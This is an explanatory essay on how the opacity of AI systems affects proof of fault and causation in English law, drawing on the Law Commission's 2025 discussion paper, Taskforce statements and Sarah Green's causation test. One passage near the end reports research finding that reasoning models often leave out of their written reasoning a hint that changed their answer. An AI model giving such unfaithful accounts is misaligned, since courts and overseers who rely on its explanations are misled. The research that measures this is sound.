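# Opacity, explainability and proof in the Law Commission's AI discussion paper

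## What does the paper mean by opacity, and what was Sarah Green's part?

Most current AI systems use machine learning. Developers set up a very large mathematical function, rather than writing out the rules that turn an input into an output, and a computer adjusts the function using large amounts of data until the outputs are good enough. The finished system may work well, but nobody, including its developers, may be able to say why it produced a particular output. This is a problem for courts, because someone who sues over an injury normally has to show what went wrong.

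The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is a short survey of such problems in the law of England and Wales. The Commission uses the word "opacity" for the difficulty, and sometimes the impossibility, of explaining how or why an AI system produced an output. Others call it the black box problem. Explainability is the opposite quality: the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. Behind the interest in both lies a worry about "liability gaps", cases in which an AI system causes harm and no natural or legal person is liable for it. (A legal person is an entity such as a company that can sue and be sued. AI systems currently have no such status.)

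### A discussion paper without proposals

Parliament created the Law Commission by an Act of 1965, and the government notice *Law Commissioner appointed* describes its role as keeping the law under review for systematic development and reform. Its chair, the Court of Appeal judge Sir Peter Fraser, told MPs how it works in the House of Commons Justice Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). Four commissioners sit under the chair, each responsible for a field of law, and the commissioner for commercial and common law covers AI. The Commission is small, and a single project may have one lawyer and one research assistant.

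In an ordinary project, the Commission first publishes a consultation paper, often hundreds of pages long, with provisional proposals and detailed questions that anyone can answer. It then publishes a final report with recommendations and sometimes a draft Bill. Ministers and Parliament decide what happens next. Fraser told the House of Commons Justice Committee that about 70% of the Commission's recommendations since 1965 have become law or policy, and that even a report the government rejects can serve as persuasive authority in the Supreme Court.

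*AI and the Law* is a discussion paper and makes no proposals, provisional or otherwise. It runs to about thirty pages, roughly a quarter of them endnotes, and the Commission calls it "intentionally high-level and less detailed than our typical law reform publications". According to PPC Land's news report, *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*, the Commission published it on 31 July 2025. In its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, the Commission says the paper aims to raise awareness and take a step towards identifying the areas most in need of reform.

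When the Commission writes that something "may be difficult to prove", it is flagging a problem that needs examining. It has not found that the existing law fails, and it says outright that some liability gaps might be acceptable, since plenty of harm already happens for which nobody is liable. The paper does not discuss making defendants disprove fault, so nobody can cite it as support for that idea. The Commission's project on product liability, which was to consider AI, was still pending at the time.

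### Why a missing explanation hurts the claimant

A judge in a civil case cannot leave a disputed fact open. It counts as proved or it does not. The burden of proof is the rule that says which party loses if the fact is not proved, and in an injury claim it mostly lies on the claimant, the person suing. The civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities: a fact counts as proved if it is more likely than not. (Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is far more.)

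Suppose a hospital's software marks a scan as clear, but the patient had a tumour that was visible on it. The developer may have trained the software on carelessly labelled scans, or the training may have been sound and this was a scan that any well-made system would occasionally get wrong. Judges rarely put numbers on such things, but if the evidence makes careless labelling 60% likely to be the cause, the patient has proved the point and the court treats it as certain. If the evidence leaves the two explanations level at 50%, the patient has not proved it, and the developer wins on that issue without having to explain anything.

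So when a fact can't be established, the side that doesn't have to prove it benefits. This effect is limited, because a claimant never needs a complete account of an accident and judges routinely draw inferences from circumstantial evidence. Opacity is a problem in cases where the missing explanation would have changed the outcome.

### Secrecy and complexity

The Commission traces opacity to two sources, secrecy and complexity, and the difference between them matters a good deal for proof.

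Secrecy is a lack of transparency about how a system was designed, developed and trained. Foundation models, large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, cost a great deal to develop, so their owners guard the technical details. Simpler tools can be just as secret. The Law Commission gives the example of *State v Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a sentencing tool whose method was a trade secret.

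Complexity can keep a system opaque even after its owner has revealed everything about it. Modern systems are enormous mathematical functions, and the Commission accepts that experts who look "under the hood" may still not find the reasons for an output. It quotes the AI developer Anthropic as saying of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

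A case from the Commission's discussion of bias also shows how the two differ. An American algorithm predicted which patients would need extra care, using each patient's past healthcare spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black and White patients with the same past spending did not necessarily have the same needs, so the algorithm picked out proportionately too few of the very sick Black patients. People could find and correct the fault because they knew which measures the algorithm used and could check whether spending was a fair proxy for need. If those measures had been a trade secret, an order to disclose them would have been enough to make that check possible.

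Suppose the developer had instead trained a large neural network on the same patients' full records. (A neural network is the usual form of machine-learning function, with numerical settings that training adjusts.) The developer hands over the data, the code and all the settings. The patients' expert now has millions or billions of numbers, none of them labelled "past spending". The network may well rely on something that tracks spending, but it would be spread across many settings and mixed up with other things. A court can order a company to produce a document it holds, but that power does not help here, because the developer is hiding nothing and the explanation does not exist.

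It would be slightly too strong to say, as a general rule, that access to a system cannot cure its opacity. The Commission says that finding the reason can be "exceedingly difficult", "if possible at all", and access at least allows an expert to run experiments on the system. A claimant who is refused disclosure also does not yet know which problem lies behind the refusal, because the system might be perfectly intelligible once opened.

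The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that prepares non-binding statements of English law, also listed "opacity of reasoning" among the characteristics of AI in its January 2026 draft on liability for AI harms, as the law firm CMS reports. Some writers question this emphasis. Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, argues that describing AI as "unexplainable" can mislead people who are trying to judge whether existing liability rules are adequate. For Kim, the main difficulty is that the chain of causation leading to the harm runs through the conduct of many people. The consumer lawyer Paterson, in *Private Law Liability for Flawed Generative and Agentic AI Services*, suggests that the legal impact of opacity "may be somewhat overstated", because courts often deal with complex and obscure events. Both points seem fair as warnings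 against treating opacity as a single obstacle to every claim, but they do not help the patient whose claim depends on the one fact that nobody can explain.

### Are people any less opaque?

An older objection, which the Commission mentions only in endnotes 39 and 72, is that people are black boxes too. Nobody can tell why a driver braked late by watching synapses fire in the driver's brain, and courts do not ask for that kind of account. They accept the explanation that the driver was looking at a phone. If the settings of a neural network are the counterpart of synapses, then anyone who complains that nobody can read them is demanding from AI something no human can supply. The Commission cites a 2019 article by Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* The Commission concedes that people are "arguably" opaque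 in the same sense and attributes the charge of a double standard to "some commentators", but does not discuss it further.

The objection fails when the opacity comes from secrecy, because a company that withholds its training records still has them, and human defendants must also produce their relevant documents. The objection is stronger when the opacity comes from complexity, and the natural reply is that a person can answer questions.

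This reply draws on the Law Commission's discussion of public authorities. An official who decides an application for a spousal visa must consider the couple's relationship and ignore the applicant's hair colour. If the applicant challenges the decision, the official can say which factors counted, and the court can compare that answer with the other evidence. With an AI system there may be no equivalent. A chatbot can be asked the same question, but the Commission warns that its answer is not necessarily reliable, because it comes from the same statistical process as the original output. The Commission also links the unreliability to current models' lack of any real understanding of the world. That premise is open to dispute, but the warning does not depend on it, because even a very capable system could generate a plausible explanation that does not match the computation behind its earlier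 output.

The reply probably goes less far than it first seems. People give false reasons too, sometimes dishonestly and sometimes because they have sincerely misread their own motives. Much of a human answer's usefulness in court comes from things such as cross-examination, penalties for perjury, emails from the time, and a judge's lifetime of experience of how people behave. Little of that carries over to text from a chatbot. On the other hand, an expert with access to an AI system can run the same case again with a single fact changed, which nobody can do with a visa official.

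The reply also matters more in some disputes than in others. In the visa case, the dispute is about the official's actual reasons. In a negligence claim, the court compares the defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, so private reasons usually matter less. The defendant in a negligence claim is in any event a person or a company. The developer's engineers can explain their choices in court as well as anyone, but they may be unable to explain how those choices led to the output that caused the harm.

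The objection therefore holds only as a point about the level of explanation required. A claimant does not need the equivalent of a brain scan. In the hospital example, it would be enough to know whether the software would have caught the tumour if the developer had labelled the training scans properly. Opacity is a legal problem when it prevents an answer at that level, and such an answer may still be possible when nobody understands the system's individual settings.

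### Sarah Green's office and public statements

Sarah Green became commissioner for commercial and common law, the post that covers AI, on 1 January 2020. Green had been a professor of private law at Bristol and, before entering academic life, a software consultant. Green was appointed for five years but stepped down early, in September 2024, as the Law Commission had announced in *Professor Penney Lewis reappointed as Commissioner*. Green was no longer a commissioner when *AI and the Law* appeared some ten months later, and Green's successor, Solène Rowan, did not take over until 8 September 2025. In the interval, David Hertzell provided what the Law Commission called "interim support and leadership" to the commercial and common law team.

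The Commission credits the paper to a central team of three. Laura Burgoyne managed the team, Saiba Ahuja was the research assistant, and Michael Workman, on secondment from the law firm Steptoe, was the lead lawyer. Steptoe describes Workman as a co-author. The team thanks seven other people by name, but not Green.

Green took an interest in AI while in office. In *Smart law*, a 2020 interview for the barristers' magazine Counsel, Sanders reports that Green had a "wish list" of technological subjects for the Commission. It included liability for malfunctioning software and the use of AI in recruitment and in disclosure, the procedure by which parties to a lawsuit reveal documents to each other. Green pointed to research showing that recruitment algorithms trained on historical data can entrench old discrimination. Green had also set up an "AI and emerging tech incubator" inside the Commission,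 meant as a standard stage for every project. The Commission doesn't mention the incubator in the 2025 paper or its announcement, so any link between the two is unconfirmed.

Green's later appearances covered other questions. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI in the Law or AI in the Place of Law?* reports that, at an Oxford colloquium in May 2023, Green wondered whether AI tools might be better suited to deciding disputes between commercial parties, who often care more about efficiency and predictability than about empathy and mercy. The programme for LawtechUK's January 2024 webinar, *Generative AI*, lists Green as chair of a panel on how English law should respond to generative AI.

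Since leaving the Commission, Green has contributed to work much closer to the subject. According to the summary of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, Green and Workman were both in the expert group that the drafters consulted. Six other lawyers wrote the text, so its treatment of opacity is not evidence of what Green thinks. None of Green's own statements described here deals with opacity, although Green wrote a book on causation in negligence before joining the Commission.

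## Why is it hard to prove fault or causation when an AI system causes harm?

Someone injured by an AI system, with no contract to rely on, would normally sue in negligence, the branch of English law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The opacity of AI systems hinders proof of causation far more than proof of duty.

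The Law Commission gives these questions only a few pages. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce discusses them at length in its statement on non-deliberate AI harms. The final version came out on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026) and is 130 pages long (Slaughter and May, *New statement on liability for AI harms*).

### What a claimant can prove without an explanation

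Whether one party owes another a duty of care depends on their relationship, which a court can usually assess without looking inside the system. In a Taskforce example that appears in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a radiologist who reads a scan owes the patient a duty of care with or without software. The company that made the scan-reading tool may owe one too, if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The maker of the underlying general-purpose model probably owes none for uses it could not foresee. A lot of this is unsettled, but only because courts have not yet ruled on it, so inspecting the network would not help.

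Breach concerns what people did, so much of the evidence is ordinary, such as which data the developer chose and what tests it ran. *You could be liable for not using AI*, by the barrister Mandagere (2026), reports that the Taskforce expects courts to concentrate on the training inputs and the testing of outputs where a system's behaviour came from machine learning. Opacity makes it harder to say which further precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. The claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. But opacity can also count against a defendant. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*, a summary of the January draft, includes the Taskforce's suggestion that courts may sometimes decide a professional should not have used an opaque system at all.

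The lack of an explanation for an AI system's output causes the most difficulty when a claimant has to prove factual causation. Under the usual test, the court asks whether the harm would have happened "but for" the breach, so it has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly. This is fairly easy with a faulty brake, because engineers know what a sound brake does. With a neural network, better training data would have changed a vast number of settings, and nobody can tell from the old settings what the retrained system would have done with a particular patient's scan.

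HSF Kramer report that the Taskforce separates two reasons for uncertainty about fault or causation: the relevant material was destroyed or never collected, or the records are complete but the system itself is opaque. The Taskforce also points out that in many cases causation doesn't depend on the nature of the AI. For example, if an operator switches off a robot's collision sensor and the robot runs into someone, nobody needs to understand the robot's neural network to show what caused the collision.

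Foreseeability limits how far liability extends. A defendant can also avoid liability if an independent event broke the chain of causation between the breach and the harm, and a developer might argue that the system's own learning was such an event. The Taskforce thinks courts would be reluctant to agree. Mandagere describes the Taskforce's analogy with children, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain even when they act deliberately. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which represents claimants' lawyers, was more concerned about the draft. It warned in its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) that treating learning as a break in the chain would leave injured people in a "justice gap".

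### The robot and the infant

The Law Commission gives the example of a domestic robot that cleans and does minor maintenance without supervision. Its makers designed it to identify people and avoid harming them, followed every applicable standard, and ran an enormous number of tests in which it never hurt anyone. In one home it injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody knows why. The system may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or it may have calculated that the home would be cleaner if the infant could not dirty it.

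The Commission sees a difficulty with the makers' obvious defence that they could not have foreseen the accident. Even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the claimant does not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the exact mechanism. It is enough to foresee that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow. So the infant's lawyers can probably prove foreseeability without explaining how the accident happened.

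They may still lose on breach. If the makers took all reasonable precautions, they were not negligent, and the foreseeability of the harm does not change that. (The infant might have a separate claim without proof of fault under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, since the robot is a physical product.)

The claim would fail even with a full explanation if that explanation showed only that a carefully made robot will very occasionally go wrong, so opacity is not to blame for that result. Opacity matters more in a variation that the Commission does not discuss, in which the makers were careful about recognising people but careless about how the robot weighed cleanliness against the safety of anyone in its way. The infant's lawyers could prove the carelessness from the design documents, but not that it caused this injury, because a blameless recognition error would explain the accident just as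 well.

The Commission also raises the problem that with AI "unexpected outcomes are expected". If that makes every harm from an unpredictable system foreseeable, then foreseeability no longer rules out any claims, and claims depend entirely on breach and causation.

### Whose conduct should the court examine?

The robot example treats the makers more or less as one defendant, but the Commission's other main example, a medical diagnosis system, has several. A healthcare provider hires a company to deliver the system. The company fine-tunes another developer's foundation model, which means training it further for the particular task. The provider compiles the data for this training with help from a specialist data firm, and another business writes the surrounding software. After testing, the provider's clinicians use the system on patients.

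The healthcare provider is the obvious defendant for a patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis, because it very likely owes the patient a duty of care. But the provider may have used the system as intended and acted reasonably. The data firm may have had considerable influence over the system's errors, but it is so far removed from the patient that its duty is doubtful. Opacity makes this worse because each firm can blame another if nobody can tell whether the error came from the original model or the later data.

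The Taskforce's final statement offers hospital patients some help. An NHS trust has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, meaning it stays responsible for their care even when it hands part of the work to someone else. A&O Shearman report that a trust could therefore be liable for a fault in a bought-in diagnostic tool even if it took all reasonable steps itself. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer.

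This may help the patient less than it seems to. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech old law part 2*, summarise the leading Supreme Court case, *Woodland v Essex County Council*, as making the trust answerable for the negligence of whoever performed the delegated work. On that reading, the patient no longer has to choose the right company to sue, but still has to prove that somebody was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. If a defect in the tool is enough on its own, the duty comes close to liability without fault, which would be a considerable step for a court.

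### A skipped test

An invented example shows how the balance of probabilities affects these claims. The developer of a diagnostic tool carelessly skips a standard test before release. The tool misses a tumour, and the patient suffers an injury that earlier treatment would have prevented. Nobody can say why the tool failed. The experts agree that the test would have caught 30% of failures like this one, and that the developer would have fixed whatever it caught.

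This patient recovers nothing, because there is a 70% chance that the tool would have missed the tumour even if the developer had run the test, so the breach probably made no difference. If there were instead a 60% chance that the test would have helped, the patient would recover full damages, with no deduction for the 40% chance that it would not. English courts apply this rule even when it looks harsh. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital's delay deprived a boy of a 25% chance of avoiding a permanent hip disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of the damages, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned the award.

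Suppose 100 patients suffer the same injury, and a test the developer skipped would have caught 30% of the failures that caused it. If experts could inspect the system and tell which failures the test would have caught, thirty patients would win and seventy would lose. Because the system is opaque, nobody can identify the thirty, so all 100 lose. If the test would have caught 60%, all 100 receive full damages, including forty whom the test would not have helped. Opacity therefore doesn't always favour the developer, but a developer who skips only tests with a catch rate below half may never have to pay damages in negligence for skipping them.

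Without a figure like this, the patient loses the claim, and few real claimants would have one. The figure has to come from a record of similar failures, which a new system may not have.

If two companies each skipped a different test, and each test would have caught a separate 30% of failures, there is a 60% chance that one company's carelessness caused the injury. Yet each company can correctly say that its own carelessness probably made no difference.

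### Inferring negligence from the accident

English courts have several ways of helping a claimant who cannot explain an accident. The oldest is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a man outside a warehouse. The court held that when something under the defendant's control causes an accident that proper care would ordinarily prevent, the accident is itself evidence of negligence unless the defendant offers an explanation. The burden of proof stays with the claimant throughout.

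A&O Shearman list "drawing inferences" among the responses to missing evidence that the Taskforce describes, though they do not name *res ipsa loquitur*. The doctrine fits the robot case badly. People know from experience that sugar rarely falls out of well-run warehouses, but they have no comparable experience of how often carefully made robots injure people. The robot was also in a customer's home, and several companies helped make it. Even if a court drew the inference, the makers could answer it with their test records without explaining what went wrong.

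Under a related principle in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's breach of duty made proof difficult. Mandagere gives the Taskforce's example of a developer that should have made sure certain inputs were recorded but did not. The principle could be quite useful against careless record-keepers, but it does not apply to a developer that logged everything and still cannot explain the output.

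### Material contribution and Fairchild

Material contribution to damage comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw*, a 1956 House of Lords decision about a worker made ill by dust. Murray and Crawford explain in *Material contribution in fact* that some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, for which the employer was not at fault, and some from swing grinders, for which it was. The worker did not have to rule out the hammer dust as a cause, only to show that the grinder dust had made more than a trivial contribution to the illness.

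Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce added this doctrine to its final statement and saw "no reason in principle" why it could not apply to AI. The Taskforce describes the doctrine as covering several wrongdoers whose breaches combine to cause one harm, which is narrower than *Bonnington* itself, where there was only one wrongdoer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin relay its example of two waste plants, one staffed by people and one using an AI system, that negligently discharge equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. If both discharges were needed to cross the threshold, however, each plant satisfies the ordinary but-for test and no special rule is necessary. The doctrine is needed when, for example, there are three plants and any two would have been enough, because each operator can then claim that the harm would have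 happened without its discharge.

None of this helps much with opacity. The river's owner knows that both plants' waste went into the water, but the patient in the skipped-test example does not know whether the missing test had anything to do with the missed tumour, and courts have resisted treating a raised risk as a contribution. CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care* describes the failure of claims over Covid deaths in care homes. The claimants could not link the infections to any breach, and the judge refused to accept a case based only on risk as material contribution. The legal publisher LexisNexis reports a Court of Appeal ruling that material contribution is "not a substitute for proof" and that judges should try the but-for test first.

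Under the exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), an increased risk of harm can be enough to establish causation. Several employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Scientists could not tell whose asbestos was responsible, so each worker would have lost against every employer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer's breach to have materially increased the worker's risk of the disease.

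The exception would change the outcome of the 30% case. The test would have reduced every 100 failures to 70, so skipping it increased the number from 70 to 100, or by about 43%. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the Supreme Court held an employer liable for mesothelioma although its asbestos had added only 18% to the background risk. But the patient might not recover full damages. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each defendant's share to the risk it had created, and Parliament reversed that only for mesothelioma.

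It is uncertain whether a court would extend the *Fairchild* exception to AI. Mandagere quotes the Taskforce as saying that the black box problem "might lead the court to approach causation in a different way", and that caution seems right. A&O Shearman note that no court has applied the exception outside personal injury, though that would not stop an injured patient from relying on it. A bigger obstacle is the requirement, explained by CMS, that current science make proof impossible. An AI system can be run again with different inputs, so a defendant will say that proof was only difficult or expensive. The *Fairchild* workers also knew that asbestos had caused their illness, whereas the patient's injury could be explained by a flaw in the tool that no reasonable test would have found.

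### Sarah Green's two-stage test

Green's book *Causation in Negligence* (2015) addresses the same group of cases. Chan's review, *Causation in Negligence by Sarah Green* (2015), sets out the book's "Necessary Breach Analysis", which has two stages. The first is to establish whether it is more likely than not that *a* defendant's breach changed the normal course of events, so that damage occurred which would not otherwise have occurred when it did. The second is to establish, for each defendant in turn, whether the effect of that defendant's breach was still operative when the damage occurred. The book is about negligence in general, not AI, so any conclusion about AI systems is an inference from this test and not a view that Green has expressed.

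The first stage is meant to consider the breaches together. When two hunters shoot someone dead at the same moment, each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Green instead asks whether the victim would have died without any breach, so neither hunter can use that excuse.

The same approach would help the patient whose two developers each skipped a test. Together, the breaches have a 60% chance of having caused the injury, so the claim passes the first stage. The second stage is less certain because nobody knows which test would have caught the failure, but Chan reports that Green's analysis would impose liability on the facts of *Fairchild*, where the uncertainty was similar. If there were only one developer, and a 30% chance that its skipped test caused the injury, the claim would fail at the first stage, because Green's analysis relaxes the ordinary rule only when the uncertainty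 is about which breach caused the injury, not whether any breach did.

Green also rejects the result in *Sienkiewicz*. Where nobody can measure the competing causes, Green would count them and let the claimant win only if the wrongful sources outnumber the innocent ones. Chan finds this "overly mechanic", because three wrongful sources of asbestos and two innocent ones may not all have contributed equally. The criticism would be even stronger for an AI system, where it isn't obvious what counts as one source.

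### Can existing law cope?

Overall, the Taskforce is confident that negligence can deal with AI failures. Mishcon de Reya quote it as finding "no conceptual reason" why it cannot, and in many cases no practical difficulty either. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the Taskforce considers causation no harder to prove than in cases without AI, and expects experts to fill many gaps by experiment.

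This is probably right for most claims, since most will depend on a person's careless use of a tool or on a test that would clearly have caught the fault. It is less convincing for the cases that worry the Law Commission. A&O Shearman report that the Taskforce itself acknowledges that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops. Whittaker, who sat in the expert group behind the statement, counts causation in opaque systems among "the most difficult challenges" in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. Older cases also support it only in part, because claimants without AI have lost for lack of proof too, as the care home families did, and *Fairchild* was an exception made because the ordinary rule would have left its claimants with nothing.

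So the confidence rests partly on a prediction that judges will widen an exception they have so far kept narrow. The Taskforce's draft said that whether courts would treat causation differently for AI "remains to be seen". APIL objected that this uncertainty makes such cases very risky for law firms, so injured people will struggle to find a lawyer. If APIL is right, the cases that could settle the law may be slow to reach court.

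## Can disclosure and expert evidence show why a system acted as it did?

The Law Commission sees three practical obstacles for a victim who has to prove why an AI system produced a harmful output. The victim will probably need an expert, and experts are expensive. The developer may withhold the data the expert needs because it is a trade secret. Even an expert who gets all the data may find no explanation. The Commission states these obstacles in a few sentences and does not discuss what a court could do about them. English courts have strong powers over withheld data but weaker ones over cost.

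### Getting hold of the records

The Civil Procedure Rules govern disclosure in England and Wales. Rule 31.4 defines a "document" as anything that records information, which includes log files and the files that hold a neural network's settings. In a typical injury claim, each side must search for documents that damage its own case or help its opponent's, as well as those it wants to rely on.

A claimant may need records before deciding whether to sue. Under rule 31.16, a court can order a likely defendant to disclose documents early if that would help to settle the dispute, deal with it fairly or save costs. The applicant normally pays the other side's costs of complying. Once a claim has begun, rule 31.17 lets the court order disclosure from third parties if their documents are likely to matter and are necessary for a fair result. A patient who sues a hospital might well need such an order,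 because the hospital knows what its scan-reading tool reported but only the developer knows how it trained the tool.

These are the main records to ask for:

| Records | What they could prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of inputs, outputs and user actions | What the system received and produced, and whether a person ignored or overrode it | Why that input led to that output |
| Test results from before release | What the developer knew about failures, and which tests it skipped | Whether a skipped test would have caught this failure |
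| Training records | Where the data came from, and how carefully people labelled it | Whether better data would have changed this output |
| Version history | Which version was running, and what the developer later changed | Whether a reasonable developer would have made the change sooner |

The middle column is mostly about breach and the last column is mostly about causation, so disclosure is much better at showing that a developer was careless than that the carelessness caused the harm.

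Companies overwrite logs and replace models, and an expert who can only test the new model may find that it never makes the mistake. Lawyers must tell their clients to preserve relevant documents once a lawsuit is in prospect, so the claimant's first letter should probably ask the developer to keep the exact version that was running at the time of the mistake.

The Commission also points out that companies in an AI supply chain can be in many countries. An English court has little direct power over a foreign company that is not a party to the case. The claimant may have to ask a court in that company's country for help, which is slow and may not work.

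### Do trade secrets block the evidence?

Confidentiality alone is not a ground for refusing disclosure. The House of Lords settled this in *Science Research Council v Nassé* (1979), where employees who alleged discrimination wanted to see confidential reports on their colleagues. The judges held that a court should order disclosure if a fair decision requires it, and can inspect the documents before deciding. Confidentiality is still a reason to ask whether the claimant could get the same information in another way.

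Judges can also limit who sees the material. In a confidentiality ring, only named people, often outside lawyers and experts, may read the documents, and they promise to keep them secret. The Court of Appeal approved such arrangements in *OnePlus v Mitsubishi* (2020), a patent dispute, but said it would be exceptionally rare to let only a party's outside advisers see documents that matter at trial. The parties were businesses worried about commercial secrets. An injured patient has no commercial use for a network's settings, and rule 31.22 generally forbids using disclosed documents outside the case, so a developer risks less by disclosing them to a patient's expert than to a rival.

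The Commission's worry about trade secrets is therefore too strong if it means that the law lets developers keep this evidence from a court. It is more convincing as a worry about the money and persistence a claimant needs to get the evidence. A developer can contest every request, and a judge may refuse to order a company to hand over an entire training set in a claim worth a few thousand pounds.

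Disclosure also covers only documents that already exist, so it does not oblige a developer to run a new test. Rule 35.9 helps a little, because it lets the court direct a party to write down and hand over information that the other party cannot reasonably get. A judge could use this to make a developer describe how it labelled its data. The EU has added disclosure measures to its own product liability rules, and CMS's *Product Liability reform* notes that the terms of reference for the Law Commission's product liability review mention them.

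### The expert

According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce also accepted in its draft statement that opacity may make expert evidence on causation necessary. A party needs the court's permission to use an expert, and the court must restrict expert evidence to what the case reasonably requires. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party paying them.

To save money, a judge can order both sides to share one expert. That works well for a routine valuation but seems riskier for AI systems, because specialists still disagree about which methods of explaining them work, and a shared expert who relies on a doubtful method may face little challenge. If each side has its own expert, the court can at least make the experts meet and list where they disagree. But then the claimant, or more likely the claimant's law firm, has to pay for one without knowing whether there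 is an explanation to find.

Experts may themselves use AI to examine a system. *Experts warned—AI use must be transparent* (New Law Journal, 2026) describes guidance under which experts remain responsible for their opinions whatever tools they use. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has since recommended that experts declare to the court any use of AI in preparing their reports. The judge would then know that an expert had used one opaque system to help interpret another, but the other side would still need to check whether the interpretation was right.

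### What can an expert learn from inside a model?

The Commission quotes Anthropic on how little anyone knows about the workings of language models. Anthropic also employs researchers in interpretability, the field that studies those workings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers built a stand-in for the model from parts that are easier to interpret, and used it to diagram which parts had influenced a particular answer.

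One of the researchers' prompts described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and several other symptoms, and asked which further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances. The diagram included parts associated with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding activity in the real model, it suggested a different symptom. This is good evidence that something like a diagnosis inside the model helped to cause the answer, and a court would find such evidence useful.

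The researchers' method would not often show why a system acted as it did. They report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They also chose which prompts to study, whereas a claimant needs an explanation of the particular output that caused the harm.

Asking the model is far cheaper, and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well it works. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and a true account of its reasoning would have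 mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Accounts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a judge should not take detail as a sign of truth.

The Commission was right to call such accounts unreliable, though they may not be worthless. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether the model detected anything unusual. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages may not hold for other systems, which would need their own tests.

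An expert witness could treat a model's account of itself as a lead. Tracing the network, with experiments like the one on pre-eclampsia, could support an opinion that a certain feature contributed to the output, but rarely that nothing else did. A trace also can't identify who was careless. Suppose an expert finds that a diagnostic tool was reacting to a scanner's label in the corner of the image rather than to the tissue. The patient would still need the training records, which might show that the developer had taken nearly all its healthy scans from one machine. The trace and the records together would make a fairly strong case.

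### Testing without an explanation

An expert can learn a lot by running the system many times, so many claimants will not need anyone to look inside the network. Suppose an expert shows a diagnostic tool 1,000 scans with tumours like the patient's, and it misses 80 of them. If comparable tools miss 20 of the same scans, the patient has useful evidence that something was wrong with the tool. But an 8% failure rate does not explain why it missed this patient's tumour, and the better tools might have missed it too.

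A different experiment addresses the but-for question more directly. In the earlier example of carelessly labelled scans, an expert with the training records and the code could correct the labels and retrain the network. Because training involves some randomness, the expert would retrain it 20 times and test each new network on the patient's scan. If 14 of the 20 detect the tumour, the best estimate is a 70% chance that careful labelling would have prevented the injury. That meets the balance of probabilities standard, even though nobody can explain the old network or any of the new ones.

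These figures are invented, and the developer's expert could challenge them. Twenty runs is a small sample (the usual 95% interval would stretch from about 46% to 88%), and the corrected labels might also contain mistakes. Cost is the bigger problem. Retraining a small network that reads scans may be affordable, but no injured person could pay to retrain a foundation model. Even so, experiments like this are probably a more promising answer to opacity than interpretability is, at least for small systems, because they don't require anyone to understand the network.

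### When a public authority uses the system

The Commission thinks opacity may be a particular problem in public law, which governs how public authorities use their powers. A court reviewing a decision often has to know how the authority reached it, and a failure rate does not show this. The authority must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and the Commission says it may be especially hard to show that an AI system has *not* taken something into account.

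Repeated tests can partly show why a system acted as it did. If the decision in the visa example changes when an expert alters only the applicant's recorded hair colour, the applicant has strong evidence that the system used an irrelevant factor. If a thousand such changes make no difference, the authority has good evidence that the hair colour recorded in the form did not affect the decision, but the system might still have responded to the hair colour in the photograph.

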